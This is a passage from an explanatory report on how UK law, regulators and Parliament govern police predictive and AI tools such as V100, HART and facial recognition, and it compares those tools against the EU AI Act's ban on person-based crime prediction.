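| If the software uses sensitive data, such as health records | Banned unless a law required or authorised them | Banned unless the person explicitly consents or a law requires or authorises them |
| What the person gets | Notice, and a month to ask for a human decision | Information, and the chance to object and get a human to step in |
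| If telling the person would harm an investigation | No equivalent exemption in these rules | The police can stay silent, but a human must reconsider the decision |

Few of the British tools in use would meet the definition. The restrictions do not apply when a human plays a meaningful part in the decision. Custody officers in Durham made the final decision about each suspect, and senior detectives discuss the men on V100 before assigning them to a local team. Software that automatically sent a formal warning to everyone with a score above 80 might meet the definition.

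The word "meaningful" comes from the 2025 Act, which tells forces to consider how far a decision rests on profiling. An officer with five hours to approve 300 names has one minute for each, barely enough to read a summary, and will probably approve nearly all of them. A court could decide that the software had made those decisions. It could also struggle to tell whether it had, because an officer who reads every file may still almost never overrule a good model.

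The EU's highest court took a stricter view in 2023, ruling that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. British courts may take that ruling into account but don't have to follow it. Ministers can change what counts as meaningful human involvement by making regulations, which get less scrutiny in Parliament than a new Act.

The 2025 Act also ended the requirement for police to log their reason for looking up or sharing a record. They still have to log when it happened and, as far as possible, who did it. The change saves officers time but makes it harder to find out later whether a risk score prompted a search of someone's records.

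### Will the new facial recognition law cover prediction?

On 4 December 2025, the government opened a consultation on a law for "biometrics, facial recognition and similar technologies". The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) calls the existing rules a patchwork. A person in Croydon who wanted to understand why police can use live facial recognition on their high street would typically have to read four pieces of legislation, a national guidance document, and the local force's own policies and assessments.

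The "similar technologies" fall into two groups. *Inferential* tools analyse people's bodies and movements, for example to alert police when someone keeps pacing at a known suicide spot. *Object recognition* tools look for things such as bags, hats and vehicles. The Home Office's example of object recognition is searching hundreds of hours of CCTV for a suspect in a particular jacket, which is AI video search. The consultation asked whether the new law should cover both groups, so video search was under consideration from the start.

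Prediction from police records fits neither group, because it uses data such as arrest counts and burglary locations and doesn't analyse people's bodies or recognise objects. JUSTICE (2026) proposed a wider test based on what a tool does, covering anything police use to identify, monitor, profile or infer information about individuals or groups. It would include person-based prediction, and perhaps some maps if police used them to profile the people of an area.

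Other public bodies mostly supported a clearer law. The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism and State Threat Legislation's *Response to Biometrics Consultation 2025/6* (2026) agrees with the Home Office that the present framework gives neither the police nor the public enough confidence. The ICO's *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026) also welcomes more clarity, but insists that data protection law stay central. Liberty (2026) said the white paper undermined the consultation by promising 40 more facial recognition vans while it was still open.

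The government had planned to reply within 12 weeks of the closing date, 12 February 2026, but took almost nine months. Ministers promised a new statutory framework and an independent oversight body in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), published on 4 November. The framework will give police specific powers and obligations and support their use of "emerging biometric and overt surveillance technologies". That description could easily cover video search, but a ranking of suspects based on crime reports would be much harder to fit within it.

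The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), a news release from the same day, says the watchdog will advise on standards and scrutinise what forces do. In extreme cases, it could seek a court injunction to stop a force using a technology. Ministers will also consult it in writing a statutory code of practice. The release says that "any technologies used by law enforcement" must be independently tested for bias by age, gender and race. Read literally, this would include crime-prediction models, but the rest of the release is about facial recognition, and only the legislation can settle how far the requirement goes.

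That legislation is the planned Police Reform Bill, which would apply to police and other public bodies in England and Wales that use biometric systems for law enforcement or certain safeguarding work, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). The government had not introduced the bill by 17 November, when William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who oversees how police use these technologies, responded to the plan. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he supports the plan but asks who will decide whether a particular use is acceptable, how to measure whether it is necessary, and whether the new body will have enough money and expertise. He also thinks Parliament must be able to add other technologies later. That could bring crime prediction under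 the law without a separate Act, depending on how broadly the bill defines what can be added.

### The register

In June 2026 the UK government promised a first version of the public register of police AI by the autumn. PoliceAI is developing the register with CENTRIC, a research centre at Sheffield Hallam University. The November news release is about facial recognition, so its failure to mention the register doesn't show that the register is late.

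The register could still leave out a lot. In June, officials were working out with police leaders what forces should disclose, and expected the policy to follow the exemptions in freedom of information law, which allow police to withhold details that could help criminals. V100 might not appear because, as the Metropolitan Police describes it, it doesn't use AI. The knife crime map could be left out for the same reason. A register of every tool that ranks people or places, however simple its arithmetic, would be more useful to someone who wants to know how police choose their targets.

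The government says it "will act" if a chief constable doesn't complete the register, but doesn't say how. JUSTICE wants PoliceAI to also publish evaluations and impact assessments. A register entry might show that a force uses a model to predict who will commit burglary, but an evaluation would also show how often the model is wrong.

### The attempt to ban predictive policing

Siân Berry, a Green MP, tried to ban predictive policing through the Crime and Policing Bill in June 2025, four months after Amnesty called for a ban. Her new clause 30 would have stopped police using automated decision-making, profiling or AI to assess how likely individuals or groups are to commit crimes. Eight other MPs sponsored it, including Zarah Sultana and Clive Lewis, Computer Weekly reported. Berry argued that such tools will always depend on flawed data from the police or other biased sources, so communities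 that police have watched too closely will look riskier. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records that MPs debated the clause alongside proposals to restrict stop and search.

The bill became the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* without Berry's clause. The government's general policy is to leave these decisions to chief officers, who are supposed to weigh a tool's accuracy, cost, lawfulness, ethics and public acceptance case by case. This lets a force keep a useful tool that a general ban would have removed. It also relies on chief officers to find the faults in their own projects, which can depend heavily on a persistent ethics committee, as the West Midlands model shows.

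Berry's ban might well have covered V100, even though most of V100's records start with a woman reporting a man she knows. Some of the ban's supporters would not have wanted that. Data protection law defines profiling as using automated processing to evaluate someone, including to predict their behaviour, and V100's software ranks men by alleged harm so that police can prevent more of it. A narrower clause could have exempted scores based only on victims' reports.

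### Which British tools would the EU ban?

The EU's AI Act has banned one kind of person-based prediction since February 2025. The ban covers AI that assesses or predicts the risk of a person committing a crime "based solely on" profiling them or assessing their personality traits and characteristics. It doesn't apply to AI that helps a human assess whether someone was involved in a crime, if objective and verifiable facts already link that person to it. The Act does not bind police in England and Wales, but it gives a way to compare their tools:

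| British tool | Would the ban cover it? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PredPol and the knife crime map | No | They rate places, not people |
| V100 and the Violence Harm Assessment | Probably not | They add up scores using rules that people wrote, so they are unlikely to count as AI |
| West Midlands model of first serious violence | Quite possibly | It scored people with no violent record, partly on their links to others |
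| Durham's HART | Arguable | It scored arrested people mainly on past offending, but predicted future crimes, not their part in the current one |
| Bristol's models of child exploitation | No | They predicted who would become a victim |
| Faculty's number-plate tool | Arguable | It picks out drivers by their journeys, though analysts add other information |
| Ministry of Justice homicide model | Not while it is only research | The Act exempts systems built solely for research |
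| AI video search | No | It looks for people or objects in existing footage |

Most of the difficult cases depend on the meaning of "solely". HART's supporters could argue that custody officers added their own knowledge of the suspect. Its critics could reply that the software itself produced the risk assessment, using only a profile. The Act's preamble gives examples of characteristics that should not be enough on their own, including where people live, how much debt they have and what type of car they drive. HART used addresses, but also a great deal of criminal history. The Act separately classes AI that assesses past criminal behaviour as high-risk, a category it regulates rather than bans, and HART would more likely have been placed there.

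A national V1000 that used machine learning would probably fall into the same category if it relied on reports of specific offences and detectives reviewed each name. The ban would be more likely to apply to a version that also scored men with no allegations against them because they resembled known offenders. It should not apply to the planned national crime map unless the software predicted which named people would offend and then plotted where they live.

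The EU ban is much narrower than Berry's clause, and a developer may be able to avoid it by adding one relevant fact to the profile. But it would have forced the West Midlands team to say what the evidence was against a person who had never been violent, a question that its ethics committee had to raise instead.

### A regulator, testing and a right to be told

Liberty wants a new, independent regulator to enforce standards for every AI system that police use. The Home Office's new regulator will start with facial recognition and similar tools, while PoliceAI tests other AI but can't stop a force from using it. JUSTICE welcomed PoliceAI on condition that it is independent, which it currently isn't, because the Home Office sets its objectives.

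The Home Office wants the new body to build on the roles of the biometrics commissioner and the Forensic Science Regulator, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. A regulator also needs staff, and the biometrics post had been empty for nearly a year before Webster took over in November 2025.

Police leaders have supported clearer rules, at least for facial recognition. Alex Murray, the director of PoliceAI, welcomed the November plan for facial recognition and said that new technology works best with strong safeguards, transparency and public accountability. His support doesn't extend to a regulator for crime prediction. In 2023 the National Police Chiefs' Council adopted a voluntary covenant that commits forces to lawful, transparent and accountable use of AI.

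For testing, Liberty wants independent checks and a clear record of how each system reaches its results. Bristol's models would have failed the record requirement because nobody could find their code. *Bridges* already requires forces to look for bias, but not to publish what they find or to reach a minimum accuracy. A legal duty to publish precision and recall, with error rates for each ethnic group, would fill much of that gap and add little extra work for a force that had tested its model properly.

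Liberty says that anyone affected by an AI-assisted decision should be told and given enough information to challenge it. This is the hardest demand to reconcile with police work, because telling people immediately would sometimes be dangerous. For example, a man who learned that he was on V100 might work out which former partner had spoken to the police. The Home Office offers a public register, which describes the tools but not the people they score, and the Metropolitan Police tells few of the people on its Violence Harm Assessment that they are on it.

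But the danger usually fades, so police could tell people they were on a list after they leave it, unless a named senior officer decides that a victim would still be at risk. An independent body could review those refusals. The same body could also check a sample of current entries on behalf of people who don't know they are listed. MPs could consider such a scheme in the Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026), announced on 25 November, before the Police Reform Bill reaches them, because the committee's remit includes the safeguards that new police technology needs.
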